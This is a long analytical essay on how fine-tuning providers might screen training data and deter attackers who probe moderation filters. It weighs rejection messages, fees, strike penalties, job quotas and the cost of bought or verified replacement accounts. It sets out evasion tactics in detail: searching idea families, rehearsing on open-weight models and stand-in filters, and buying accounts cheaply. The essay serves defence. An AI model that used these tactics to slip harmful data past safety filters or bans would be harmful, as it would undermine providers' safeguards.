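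A fine-tuning provider could do the same by keeping the automatic notice vague and explaining more to customers who identify themselves. But the comparison has limits. A card thief only needs to learn which cards on a list work, while someone probing a fine-tuning filter needs to know what to change. An honest cardholder may also notice a strange payment and complain to the bank, but a rejected fine-tuning job has no comparable victim. And a cardholder can resolve a declined payment by proving that the card is theirs, whereas proving their identity to a fine-tuning provider doesn't show that a customer's data is harmless.

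### When a reason helps an attacker more than an honest customer

The case for withholding reasons is strongest when one reason can rule out many ideas at once. Without reasons, the attacker with 1,000 ideas, only one of which works, needs about 500 jobs on average. Suppose the ideas fall into 20 families of 50 similar ones, and each rejection also reveals whether every idea in that family would fail. The attacker can then try one idea from each family until they find the right one, and work through the rest of that family, which takes about 35 jobs on average. By comparison, a line number saves the honest customer with one flagged record among 1,000 only ten jobs.

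But an honest customer needs to know which records broke which rule, while an attacker needs to know how the filter recognised the disguise. "Lines 12 and 40 contain graphic violence" is very useful to someone who included those lines by accident, but of little use to someone who already knows what is in the file. The exception is an attacker who hid harmful material in only some of the lines, because the message would reveal which of those lines had been found.

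If a provider gives reasons for rejecting obvious violations but not disguised ones, an attacker whose file is rejected without a reason can infer that the provider recognised the disguise. To avoid this, the provider would have to withhold the reason from some honest customers whose files it rejects, or give the attacker a truthful but general reason, such as the broad category of harm.

OpenAI said it kept its messages about images vague to prevent abuse. The argument against withholding reasons is that when attackers are rare, even a low false positive rate means most rejections go to honest customers. Suppose a service handles 100,000 jobs, 100 of them from attackers. If the filter rejects 95% of the attackers' jobs and wrongly rejects 1% of the honest ones, it sends 95 rejections to attackers and 999 to honest customers. Providers don't publish the real figures.

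Honest customers are also less prepared than attackers for a rejection without a reason. An attacker expects rejections and can plan a search, whereas a customer who thinks their data is clean has no theory to test. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, the customer who cut a file from 120 lines to 15 had used OpenAI's public moderation model at a very strict setting, and still had to remove a few lines about politics by hand. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* tried GPT-4.1, its two smaller versions and all the GPT-4o models, got the same result each time, and then asked OpenAI's staff to explain. To the provider, this kind of trial and error may look a lot like probing. Better explanations would lead to fewer such jobs and make real probes easier to notice.

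### The public moderation model as a guide

When a rejection doesn't include a reason, many customers use OpenAI's public moderation model to look for one. The model is free, and for each text it returns an overall flag and a score between 0 and 1 in each of 13 categories. In its guide, OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic blocking decisions. OpenAI doesn't say there whether the fine-tuning filter uses the same model.

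Customers often assume that withholding the reason helps. In the forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer had run every record through the moderation API, joining the messages in each conversation so that they would be checked together. OpenAI still rejected the file. The customer asked whether the fine-tuning filter was stricter or whether there was a hidden limit on the total risk in a file. The only reply came from another customer with the same problem.

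The customer first says that the model flagged no records and later says that it flagged "hardly anything". The customer's program wrote the approved records to a new file, but the customer seems to have uploaded the original dataset, so any flagged records would still have been in it. A few flagged records might explain the rejection if OpenAI's limit is low. This explanation doesn't work for the customer in *Fine-tuning blocked*, who reported no flags at a much stricter setting.

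Part of the mismatch may come from the categories. OpenAI evaluates fine-tuned models on 13 categories, and only nine of them are among the public model's 13. The other four are propaganda, advice that violates OpenAI's policies, and two kinds of sensitive data. A file full of political persuasion or personal records could therefore score close to zero on the public model and still produce a fine-tuned model that fails the evaluation. OpenAI doesn't publish the categories it uses to screen data. If they resemble the evaluation categories, that could explain why one customer had to delete lines about politics.

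The public model can also flag good data. OpenAI warns that a refusal may trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content it is refusing. A customer training a model to turn down dangerous requests would have to include such refusals, but might delete them if a check of the file flagged them, which would make the resulting model less safe.

The public model can help an honest customer find likely problems, since a high score is a good reason to check a record. But a file with only low scores can still fail.

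An attacker can get some free practice on the public model by sending it as many versions of a text as they like and seeing exact scores, which no rejection message contains. This helps someone with an openly harmful file find its most obvious parts. It helps much less with a file that looks innocent, because that file would pass the public model from the start and the attacker would still know nothing about the private filter. OpenAI also says it plans to keep upgrading the public model, so developers who rely on the scores may have to recalibrate, and an attacker's notes on the old scores would also become outdated.

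If OpenAI offered the private filter as a free checking tool, honest customers could fix their files before submitting them, but attackers would get the equivalent of AVCheck. OpenAI could at least see who was using it and how often, which antivirus companies could not do with AVCheck. A compromise would be a tool that names the likely category but gives no score, and that limits the number of checks.

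### Secret rules in theory

Economists and computer scientists study a similar problem called strategic classification. A decision-maker, such as a bank assessing loan applications, uses a rule to accept or reject people, and people change what they submit to be accepted. Most of this work assumes that everyone knows the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme et al., 2021) considers people who have to estimate it from a sample of earlier decisions. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the decision-maker's error rate with a secret rule minus its error rate with the same rule made public. A positive value means the decision-maker makes fewer errors by publishing the rule.

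This can happen because people who set a good rule take into account others' efforts to meet it. A bank that expects applicants to improve their applications will set a higher standard. If qualified applicants don't know the standard, some make the wrong improvements or none at all, and the bank turns down people it wanted to accept.

The condition that Ghalme and colleagues give for a positive price comes down to a short argument. Let e be the error rate when the rule is public, and let d be the share of people who get a different verdict because the rule is secret. For each of those people, one of the two verdicts is right and the other is wrong. At most e of the people had a wrong verdict under the public rule, so secrecy can correct at most e and must spoil at least d − e. The price of opacity is therefore at least

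(d − e) − e = d − 2e

Secrecy must raise the decision-maker's error rate whenever the share of people whose verdict it changes (d) is more than twice the share a public rule would judge wrongly (e). For example, if a public rule would judge 3% of people wrongly and secrecy changes the verdict for 10%, secrecy adds at least 4 percentage points to the error rate.

The argument applies well to honest customers with fixable data. Nearly all of them would end up with the right verdict if they knew what to remove, so most of the verdicts that secrecy changes would change for the worse. Skilled attackers, however, might be able to use a published rule to get through, in which case e would be large and the provider could conclude nothing from the condition.

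The error rate also counts a wrongly rejected customer and a wrongly accepted attacker equally. A provider may think that one harmful model is as bad as 100 rejected honest jobs. For that provider, secrecy could be worthwhile even if it increased the number of errors, as long as the errors it prevented were wrongly accepted attackers.

A provider can disclose part of its rule rather than all or none of it. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Lee Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies a decision-maker who reveals only some true information about the rule, and shows that this can improve the decision-maker's accuracy even though it makes manipulation easier. Naming the harm category without the line is a partial disclosure of this kind, but the paper's model doesn't establish that harm categories are the right thing to disclose.

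### Does European law require a reason?

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give customers a "clear and specific statement of reasons" for certain restrictions imposed because the customer's content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. This applies to business customers as well as private individuals.

It isn't clear whether hosted fine-tuning counts as a hosting service. The Act defines hosting as storing information that customers provide, at their request, and its preamble gives cloud computing as an example. Fine-tuning customers upload files for the provider to keep, but they pay mainly for the training, so a provider could argue that storage is incidental.

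The rejection would also have to be one of the restrictions the Act lists, which include removing content or making it less visible, restricting payments, suspending or ending the service in whole or in part, and suspending or closing an account. The nearest item is a partial suspension of the service, but one rejected job fits that description poorly because the customer usually still has the file, the account and the right to submit another job. A ban after several rejections fits the list much better. Article 17 is therefore more likely to apply to banned accounts than to rejected jobs, though courts do not appear to have ruled on the question.

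If the duty did apply, the provider would have to state the facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, which term the content broke and why, and how the customer can contest the decision. The explanation must be as precise as is reasonably possible in the circumstances. OpenAI's data-screening notice would probably fall short, because it gives two possible causes without saying which applies. Azure's harm categories would come closer to meeting the standard. The article doesn't expressly require line numbers, and a provider could argue that more detail isn't "reasonably possible" because it would help people evade the filter. The duty has an exception for deceptive bulk advertising, but not for customers whom the provider merely suspects of probing.

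### Four policies compared

| Policy | Honest customer | Attacker | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasons: line numbers and rule broken | Can fix or remove the records at once | Learns which parts of the file the filter detected | Helps most with files that are only partly disguised |
| Categories only | Can narrow the search, but still has to find the records | Learns which kind of harm to disguise better | Of little use when the filter has misread harmless data |
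| Bare rejection | Has to search by trial and error, or give up | Learns only whether the attempt worked | Produces repeated honest jobs that look like probes |
| Reasons after a human appeal | Gets a full answer later, and possibly a reversal | Has to show the file to a person to learn more | Takes staff time, and staff can reveal too much |

Withholding the reason for a rejection makes most sense when a provider has strong evidence of an attack. Doing it to everyone would certainly make things harder for honest customers, but might not hinder attackers. Kaneko and Baldwin's results suggest that such a policy slows only attackers who adjust each attempt based on the last one.

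Naming the category of the violation is a reasonable default. An attacker usually knows which category their file belongs to and so learns little from the name, while an honest customer may not realize that anything in the file resembles, for example, self-harm. An attacker learns more if the category changes between attempts, because they can then tell that an edit had an effect.

Giving full reasons for a rejection makes it easier to remove a record, but it doesn't correct a false positive. If the filter mistakes a medical text for sexual content, the customer can use the line number to find and delete a useful record, but only an appeal can get that record accepted. In an appeal, a reviewer sees the file and can ask what the model is for. An attacker with an openly harmful file has good reason to avoid that, although one with a well-disguised file may get past the reviewer.

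The customer who received row numbers in OpenAI's image thread in effect won an informal appeal, but only because someone happened to reply. With a formal appeals process, a provider could offer the same help to every customer, limit the number of appeals per account, and tell reviewers which details about the filter not to reveal. A provider can also delay its answers. The delay is a smaller burden on an honest customer with one file than on an attacker who needs each answer to plan the next attempt.

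## What does each attempt cost, and do limits on jobs matter?

An attacker can keep trying after a rejection, whether or not the provider gives a reason, as long as another attempt is worth it. Each attempt involves a training fee, a wait for a verdict and the labour of preparing the file. If the provider flags the job, the attacker also faces a penalty, usually a strike, which is a rejection that counts towards suspension of the account. Providers publish their fees, but the wait, the labour and the penalty have to be estimated.

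### The training fee

Providers usually charge for fine-tuning by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. They multiply the number of tokens in the training file by the number of epochs, as *About supervised fine tuning for Gemini models*, a copy of Google's documentation, explains. The current price list, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, has training prices of $25 per million tokens for GPT-4.1 and $5 for GPT-4.1 mini. With examples of 1,000 tokens each and three epochs, a job costs:

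| Examples in the file | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the minimum) | $0.15 | $0.75 |
| 500 | $7.50 | $37.50 |
| 5,000 | $75 | $375 |

Fine-tuning the best models used to cost more. In 2024, OpenAI's *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning* listed $90 per million tokens for GPT-4 and $45 for the first version of GPT-4o. By January 2025 the price for GPT-4o was $25, so one pass through 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each cost $125, the same as for GPT-4.1 today.

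The attack that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards in 2023 cost less than $0.20 because it needed only ten examples. Microsoft later charged $8 per million tokens for that model, and at that rate $0.20 buys 25,000 tokens. The same number of tokens would cost about $0.63 with GPT-4.1, which is still too little to deter anyone.

An attacker can keep the fee low by submitting small files, but the results don't always apply to larger ones. Ten records may show how a filter treats a certain kind of text if it judges each record separately. But if the filter rejects files with "too many" bad examples, the result for ten records may not hold for 5,000. Post-training evaluation is even harder to test cheaply, because a small file may change the model less than the full file would.

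Small probes used to cost much more on Azure. *Pricing Update* (AliciaFrame, 2024), a post on Microsoft's blog, announced that Azure would charge by the token instead of by the hour, which made prices easier for honest customers to predict. Microsoft gave two timed jobs as examples. One trained on 45,000 tokens for three epochs, took an hour and a half, and cost $1.08 under the new system. At the old rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, at least $45 an hour, it would have cost more than $67, so the change cut its price by 98%. The other job trained on 2.2 million tokens and cost about $18, compared with at least $56 before.

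On top of the training price, Microsoft charges an hourly hosting fee for a fine-tuned model on Azure, even if nobody uses it, and a fee for use. An attacker whose job passes has to pay these fees to find out whether the model does what they wanted. But Microsoft also offers a "developer" training tier at half the standard global price. It runs on spot capacity, which is spare computing power that Microsoft can take back, so an attacker who doesn't mind interruptions can probe for less.

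### What happens to the fee when a job fails

According to Microsoft, Azure doesn't charge for jobs it rejects for harmful content, whether the data fails screening or the finished model fails its evaluation. In the second case, Azure has already done all the training.

Not charging for rejected jobs is fair to honest customers, who don't get a model and couldn't have checked the file against Azure's filter beforehand. The filter may also be wrong, and if Microsoft charged for rejections, it would earn money from the filter's mistakes and have less reason to reduce them. In the earlier example of 100,000 jobs, the filter rejected 999 honest jobs and 95 from attackers. At $125 per rejected job, the provider would collect about $125,000 from honest customers and $12,000 from attackers.

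But free rejections also mean that an attacker pays only for jobs that pass. Let f be the training fee and p the chance that a job fails, and suppose each attempt has the same chance. The attacker needs 1/(1 − p) attempts on average to get one job through. If the provider charges for every attempt, the expected bill is

f / (1 − p)

If rejections are free, the attacker expects to pay one fee, f. With a fee of $125 and a failure rate of 95%, that is $125 instead of $2,500. The attacker may have to pay more than once, because some jobs that pass will produce models useless for their purpose.

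The fee is now poorly targeted against attackers who want information, because a rejection that reveals something is free while a pass costs the full price. Microsoft bears the cost of rejected jobs, which is small if the rejection comes at data screening but could be considerable if it comes after training. A provider could limit this by waiving the fee for an account's first few rejections and charging for later ones, though some honest customers also need many attempts.

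When a customer cancels a job, Together AI, which sells fine-tuning of open-weight models, bills for the training steps already completed, according to its *Understanding refunds when canceling fine-tuning jobs* (2025). For reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI likewise charges for the work done before cancellation, but not for work lost when training fails. Under rules like these, customers who only want to learn whether their data passes screening can cancel when training starts and pay for very little of it. The full fee therefore matters mainly to someone who wants the finished model or wants to learn how it is judged.

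### Waiting and labour

The wait depends on the stage at which the job stops. In the forum customer's log, file validation took seconds, but the job ran for almost an hour and a half before it failed at the last stage. Queues can make the wait much longer. Zhou (2025, June) reported in *Fine-Tuning Model Stuck* that a job to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on Azure had waited more than 12 hours behind other jobs.

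A smaller file doesn't necessarily shorten the wait. Of Microsoft's two timed jobs, the one with far fewer tokens took 15 minutes longer. This suggests that part of the time is fixed overhead, though two jobs are too few to establish a general rule. If so, an attacker who shrinks the file to make a probe almost free could still have to wait about an hour for the result.

Waiting is a bigger problem for attackers who plan each file around the previous verdict. For 20 files they have to wait 20 times, which takes most of a day if each verdict takes an hour. An attacker who already has 20 finished files can submit them all and come back the next day.

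There seem to be no published figures for labour, so any estimate is a guess. If an attacker spends half an hour on each file and values their time at $40 an hour, 20 attempts cost $400 in labour, more than three times the $125 fee for the one attempt that passes. AI agents could reduce the labour considerably by revising and resubmitting files themselves, as the agents in Anthropic's malware case did.

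### Adding the penalty

Research on evading filters usually measures the cost of an attack by its total number of queries. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) argues that this is misleading, because an attacker can lose an account when the filter flags a query, while an unflagged query costs almost nothing. In the paper's tests of existing attacks on image classifiers, the filter flagged between 50% and 84% of the queries.

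Their cost formula follows from adding up the two kinds of query. Let Q_total be the number of queries and Q_flagged the number that the filter flags. Every query has a base cost, c₀, and a flagged query has an additional cost, c_flagged. The unflagged queries cost (Q_total − Q_flagged) × c₀ altogether, and the flagged ones cost Q_flagged × (c₀ + c_flagged). Adding these gives

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

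Debenedetti and colleagues attacked a commercial detector of pornographic images with two methods. An existing method needed 225 queries, and the detector flagged 172 of them. A more cautious method needed 311 queries for the same result, but the detector flagged only 79.

The detector had no penalty for flagged images, so the account estimates use Meta's, which stops a Facebook user from posting for one day after seven violations. If an attacker abandons each account at that point, the existing method uses up about 25 accounts and the cautious method about 12. The real difference could be smaller, since a patient attacker could wait out the day. If the attacker instead abandons each account at Meta's 30-day restriction, which follows ten violations, the existing method uses up 18 accounts and the cautious method eight.

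The cautious method uses 86 more queries and saves 93 flags, so it is cheaper whenever

86 × c₀ < 93 × c_flagged

That means the penalty only has to exceed about 92% of the base cost, which it easily does on social media. Facebook lets users upload 1,000 photos to an album, and X lets them post 2,400 times a day, but a few violations can get an account restricted. From such figures, Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one.

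The ratio for fine-tuning must be much lower, because even a job that passes can cost over $100 and take an hour. Free rejections lower it further. If the provider waives a fee of f for a flagged job and imposes a strike that costs the attacker P, then

c_flagged = P − f

Suppose, for illustration, that the two image attacks consisted of fine-tuning jobs at $125 each, ignoring waiting and labour. If the provider charges for every job, the cautious method is cheaper once a strike costs the attacker more than about $116. If rejections are free, the threshold rises to about $241. Below the threshold, the careless method is cheaper, even though the provider rejects more of the jobs. If rejections are free and there are no strikes, a rejection costs the attacker less than a pass.

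A provider that waives the fee therefore needs a penalty to replace it, one that grows with each rejection so that an honest customer with one or two hardly notices it. OpenAI and Microsoft don't state in their price lists or rejection messages how many rejected jobs lead to a suspension. An attacker who needs 20 attempts to get one job through would collect 19 strikes. With seven strikes per account, that would use up two accounts and five of the seven strikes on a third.

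Losing an account matters more if it is hard to replace. OpenAI closed fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026. On 2 July, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it also excluded organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. An attacker who loses an eligible account can't replace it by signing up again, and would have to buy or steal another.

### When unflagged attempts aren't free

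The most cautious attacks in the 2023 paper avoid flags by making an enormous number of unflagged queries. This makes sense only if unflagged queries cost next to nothing. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, extend the approach to any ratio between the two costs. They set the cost of an unflagged query at 1 and call the cost of a flagged one c*, so the total is

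cost = N_flagged × c* + N_unflagged

Here N_flagged and N_unflagged are the numbers of flagged and unflagged queries. In the notation of the earlier formula, c* is (c₀ + c_flagged) / c₀. When c* is 1, all queries cost the same and only their total number matters, but as c* grows towards infinity, only the number of flagged queries matters.

Salmani and colleagues use an example from X to show why the ratio matters. One of the cautious attacks makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If X suspends an account after ten violations, the flagged queries use up ten accounts. But X also limits each account to 2,400 posts a day, so an attacker who switches accounts at each daily limit needs about 400 accounts for the unflagged queries. The unflagged queries, supposedly the smaller burden, therefore take about 40 times as many accounts as the flagged ones. By fitting the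 attack to the ratio, Salmani and colleagues improved on earlier methods by up to 40% in some settings.

In the same example, one account could make the million posts in about 14 months, so the attacker doesn't strictly need 400 accounts. A daily limit on attempts forces the attacker to either wait longer or use more accounts, and they will choose whichever is easier.

If rejections are free and penalties are weak, c* for fine-tuning can fall below 1. Salmani and colleagues assume c* is at least 1, but note that their approach is almost the same for lower values. Their formula applies to training files, but the 40% figure may not, because all their experiments used image classifiers.

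### Current limits on jobs

As of March 2026, Azure limited how many jobs a customer could run at once but listed no daily limit. The limits applied to each resource, or copy of the service that a customer had set up. According to Microsoft, a resource could run three training jobs at a time, or five on the developer tier, with up to 20 more in the queue and 100 in total. A job could train on up to two billion tokens, counting each epoch separately, and run for up to 720 hours.

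These limits have loosened. In July 2025, Microsoft allowed only one running job per resource. A customer can also have up to 30 resources per region in each subscription, Azure's unit for billing and quotas.

Google's default is stricter in one respect. Each project can run at least one tuning job at a time, and customers can ask for more, but the quota covers all regions and models together, so spreading jobs across regions doesn't get around it. A customer's post in *FINE-TUNING TRAINING* mentions an OpenAI limit of three active or queued jobs for a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Because queued jobs counted, a customer couldn't leave a long list of files to run overnight.

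Providers need quotas to share out computing power, whether or not anyone is probing. Microsoft gives priority for quota increases to customers who actively use their existing quota. If it treats requests for more training jobs the same way, an account that submits jobs constantly will get priority over one that rarely does. That makes sense for managing capacity, but a limit on probing would need to do the opposite.

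### How long would a large search take?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, defeated two deployed prompt filters while learning only one bit from each query. One attack took 660,000 queries and cost $330, and the other took 800,000 queries and cost $210, so each query cost about a twentieth of a cent or less. The institute used accounts that were exempt from bans. The result suggests that an attacker who can send enough queries can defeat a filter even when it reveals only its verdict.

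An attacker can't submit queries nearly as often through fine-tuning jobs. If each job takes an hour and a resource runs three at a time, it can complete 72 a day, so 660,000 jobs would take about 25 years. The table compares this with other quotas and with the 500 jobs that an attacker with 1,000 unrelated ideas needs on average.

| Azure quota, with one-hour jobs | Jobs per day | Time for 660,000 jobs | Time for 500 jobs |
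|---|---|---|---|
| One resource, July 2025 limit (1 at a time) | 24 | 75 years | 21 days |
| One resource, standard tier (3 at a time) | 72 | 25 years | 7 days |
| One resource, developer tier (5 at a time) | 120 | 15 years | 4 days |
| 30 resources, standard tier | 2,160 | 10 months | 6 hours |
| 30 resources, developer tier | 3,600 | 6 months | 4 hours |

The last two rows are for one region of one subscription, so an attacker with more regions or subscriptions could finish sooner if Azure had enough capacity. Zhou's 12-hour wait suggests that Azure is sometimes short of capacity.

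These times also leave out the limit of 100 jobs per resource, which may matter more than the limit on how many run at once. At 72 jobs a day, a resource reaches 100 in about 33 hours. If customers can delete old jobs or resources to make room, the limit is only a nuisance. If they can't, 660,000 jobs would require 6,600 resources, or 22 subscriptions that each had the maximum of 30 resources in each of ten regions. Even then, 500 jobs would require only five resources.

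Quotas on simultaneous jobs matter only if the attacker has several files ready to submit. An attacker who needs each verdict before writing the next file is limited by the length of a job instead, and can complete at most 24 one-hour jobs a day.

Cost would be a serious obstacle to a search on this scale. At 75 cents per job for ten-example GPT-4.1 files, 660,000 jobs would cost $495,000, about 1,500 times what the Institute paid for the same number of prompts. If half the jobs failed and the provider waived their fees, the bill would still be almost $250,000. Running 500 jobs would cost at most $375.

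### Why 25 years overstates the protection

The comparison counts one job as one prompt, but a job can contain thousands of examples. If a rejection message includes a count or identifies the flagged records, an attacker can learn from one job what would take thousands of prompts. Even a bare pass or fail can cover many records at once, so an attacker can find one flagged record among 1,000 in ten jobs by testing half of the remaining records each time.

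A pass-or-fail verdict still carries at most one bit, so this doesn't mean that an attacker could fit 660,000 prompts into a few large files. But the Institute's queries may have carried much less than one bit each on average, if many of the answers were predictable, so a search that chose its files well could need far fewer verdicts.

Assuming one hour per job also overstates how much the limits slow an attacker, because a job that fails data screening never reaches training. If screening takes five minutes and every file fails there, one resource running three jobs at a time could return 864 results a day. The 25 years would shrink to about two. An attacker trying to get past post-training evaluation would still have to wait for training to finish.

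Account bans and model retirements work in the provider's favour. The Institute's accounts were exempt from bans, but an ordinary customer with even a few hundred rejections might lose their account. Any search that takes years, or even ten months, also risks producing a method for a model that is no longer available. OpenAI says its August 2025 GPT-5 snapshot will shut down in December 2026, after 16 months, though Azure sets its own schedule.

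The calculation counts only the attempts the provider sees, which is its largest gap. An attacker can first train an open-weight model on the same file, or test the file against a stand-in for the provider's filter. The provider can't reject these tests, and the attacker pays only for computing and labour.

Rehearsing on an open-weight model can show whether a file teaches the harmful skill at all, so the attacker can avoid submitting hosted jobs with files that wouldn't work. The result is useful even though it may carry over imperfectly to a different model. Rehearsal is less informative about whether the provider will reject the file, because that depends on thresholds the attacker can't see and on a private filter that OpenAI's public moderation model appears to match poorly.

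Evidence from image classifiers supports this. Debenedetti and colleagues note that an attacker can develop an altered image on a stand-in model and then try it on the real one. Testing on the stand-in doesn't cause any flags on the real model, but the attack succeeds less often than one developed by querying the real model directly.

Even an imperfect rehearsal can save a lot of jobs. Suppose the attacker with 1,000 ideas uses a stand-in to discard 900 of them. If the one that works is among the remaining 100, the attacker needs about 50 hosted jobs on average instead of 500. On a single Azure resource, that cuts a week of submissions to less than a day and also reduces the number of strikes. If the working idea was among the 900 discarded, the attacker runs all 100 jobs without success.

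The attacker could improve the stand-in by training it on the real filter's verdicts. But Debenedetti and colleagues point out that this requires flagged examples as well as accepted ones, and the attacker can get flagged examples only by submitting files that the provider flags. This training therefore uses up strikes, and it is worthwhile only if it saves more of them later.

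## What does it cost a banned attacker to come back?

Strikes deter an attacker only because enough of them lead to a ban, and a ban costs the attacker no more than an equally useful replacement account. If a provider bans an account after seven strikes and a replacement costs $1, each strike costs the attacker about 14 cents. In the earlier comparison of two attacks, with $125 jobs and free rejections, caution saved money only if a strike cost more than about $241. With seven strikes per account, a replacement would have to cost more than about $1,700 for caution to save money.

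A banned attacker has to sign up for a new account. If the provider lets only established customers fine-tune, the attacker has to become one again. They also lose any fine-tuned model in the banned account.

Extra accounts are useful even to an attacker who hasn't been caught, because providers set quotas per account. With ten Azure subscriptions instead of one, the search that took ten months in the earlier estimate would take about one month, if Azure had the capacity.

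### Why cheap identities defeat quotas

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur explained why a limit per identity fails when one person can have many identities. He was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers cooperate without a central operator. Such a network may store a file on several computers so that no single bad one can destroy it, but this doesn't help if one computer is posing as all of them.

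Suppose a network makes each newcomer prove that it has some resource, for example by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. The test can't demand more than the weakest honest participant can supply, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ participants. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resources for each one and create any number of identities. Douceur concluded that large networks can't prevent this in practice without a trusted authority that vouches for each identity.

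A fine-tuning provider controls who can open an account, but it knows little about the strangers who sign up. If it sets a $50 deposit so that small customers can afford it, an attacker with $5,000 can open 100 accounts. If it requires a phone number, it can refuse to accept the same number twice, but it can't stop the attacker from renting another. A sign-up requirement is therefore a stronger barrier if an outside party, such as a bank or a government, limits how many of the required item one person can get.

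### Email addresses and phone numbers

Confirming an email address takes an honest customer a minute and stops people from signing up with invented addresses, but attackers can buy real ones in bulk. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought more than 120,000 fake Twitter accounts, with Twitter's permission, from 27 sellers over ten months, at a median price of 4 cents each. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost about 56% more than those without one, a difference of less than 2 cents.

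A phone number is harder to get, because someone has to pay for a SIM card or a virtual number. Sellers get round this by receiving the sign-up codes on numbers they control. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) introduced an index that tracks their prices for more than 500 platforms. The table combines the index's averages for the year to July 2025 with the older prices from Thomas and colleagues.

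| What was for sale | Period | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Hotmail account | 2012–13 | $0.004 to $0.03 |
| Twitter account, email not confirmed | 2012–13 | $0.03 on average |
| Twitter account, email confirmed | 2012–13 | $0.047 on average |
| Facebook account, phone not confirmed | 2012–13 | $0.10 |
| Facebook account, phone confirmed | 2012–13 | $0.45 to $1.50 |
| Phone verification, Russia | 2024–25 | $0.08 on average |
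| Phone verification, UK | 2024–25 | $0.10 on average |
| Phone verification, US | 2024–25 | $0.26 on average |
| Phone verification, Australia | 2024–25 | $3.24 on average |
| Phone verification, Japan | 2024–25 | $4.93 on average |

Thomas and colleagues say that phone-verified accounts cost up to 150 times as much as Twitter accounts without phone verification, but that figure compares accounts on different websites. On Facebook, accounts with a confirmed phone number cost 4.5 to 15 times as much as those without, though the researchers couldn't check whether the Facebook offers were genuine.

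Phone verification doesn't seem to have become more expensive since 2013, when sellers advertised small orders at 25 cents per verification, almost the same as the recent US average. Prices are much higher in Japan and Australia because SIM cards cost more there and buyers have to show photo ID. A provider could accept only numbers from expensive countries, but that would shut out most of its honest customers.

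The advertised price can be misleading because some verifications fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked only 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of number, since many platforms block virtual numbers, while a number on a physical SIM looks like any other customer's. If buyers had to pay for failures, each successful verification at the average US price would cost about $1.24 from the worse seller and at most 29 cents from the better one. Blocking virtual numbers may also exclude small businesses that use internet phone services.

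An account with an AI company may cost more than these averages, but the price would have to be far higher to matter. The attacker with 1,000 unrelated ideas needs about 500 jobs on average, and all but one fail. If the provider bans an account after seven rejections, the attacker needs 72 accounts, which cost less than $19 in total at 26 cents each.

### Payment cards and spending history

Requiring a payment card lets the provider refuse a second account on the same card, or notice that several accounts share one. It also excludes honest people who don't have a card the provider accepts. An attacker can use prepaid or stolen cards, although a stolen card may stop working once its owner complains. Paying under several names isn't hard, and Thomas and colleagues did it, with permission, to hide their identity from the account sellers. Neither they nor the Cambridge team measured how much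 a card requirement adds to the price of an account.

A provider can also make customers spend money or wait before fine-tuning. Suppose it requires $200 of spending over at least 30 days. The 72 accounts would then cost $14,400 instead of $19, but the wait would still be only 30 days if the attacker opened them all at once. Each strike would cost about $29, well below $241.

Account sellers can let accounts age before selling them, so the buyer doesn't have to wait. Half the Twitter accounts that Thomas and colleagues bought were at least 31 days old, and one seller's were typically almost a year old. Sellers advertised the accounts' age as an advantage because Twitter needed stronger evidence to disable an older account. A seller who lets other people use the accounts while they age can recover some of the money spent on them and make them look more ordinary.

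Honest newcomers have to meet the same requirement. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies communities in which anyone can abandon a bad reputation and return under a new name. Cooperation can survive if established members treat newcomers poorly until they have "paid their dues", but this hurts every honest newcomer. For a small company that wants to fine-tune one model, $200 and a month's delay could be worse than a rejected job.

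### Identity documents

Government ID checks are the first of these barriers that can limit each person to one account. OpenAI began offering them to organizations in April 2025, in return for access to advanced models and other features, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). The current rules, in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, require an original, physical ID rather than a scan, screenshot or digital ID, and sometimes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organization, and anyone who tries to verify more may lose access. OpenAI says it may require verification for certain products, features and models, but doesn't specify whether these include fine-tuning.

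Anthropic's rules are similar. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says the company may ask for verification when a customer tries to use certain capabilities, or during routine platform checks. An outside company, Persona, collects the ID and any selfie. Anthropic doesn't mention a limit of one account per person, although it could still recognise a document it had seen before. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic also hasn't said what share of users will have to verify.

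If a provider required ID for fine-tuning and enforced a limit of one account per person, an attacker who needed 72 accounts would need 72 people's documents. They could pay people to verify accounts for them, buy verified accounts, or use stolen or forged documents. The person who shows the ID may not be the one who writes the training files.

Some honest customers don't have an accepted document or don't want to give one to an AI company, and the check rejects others by mistake. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a solo developer from Taiwan describes submitting a national ID in Chinese for an account in English. The system reported a mismatch and didn't allow a second attempt with a passport. OpenAI says that its staff can't override a result and that it can't give more details about a decision, so the customer learns as little as they would from a rejected training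 file. Customers who fail the check keep the access they already had, and some can retry or appeal. Anthropic allows several attempts and then offers a form for contacting its staff.

### Company checks

OpenAI sometimes checks the business too. It can ask for a company's legal name, address, registration or tax number and official documents, and for evidence that the applicant is authorized to apply. It may compare these with official records and screen the company for risk. Anthropic asks organizations for a name, address and registration number, as well as a person's ID.

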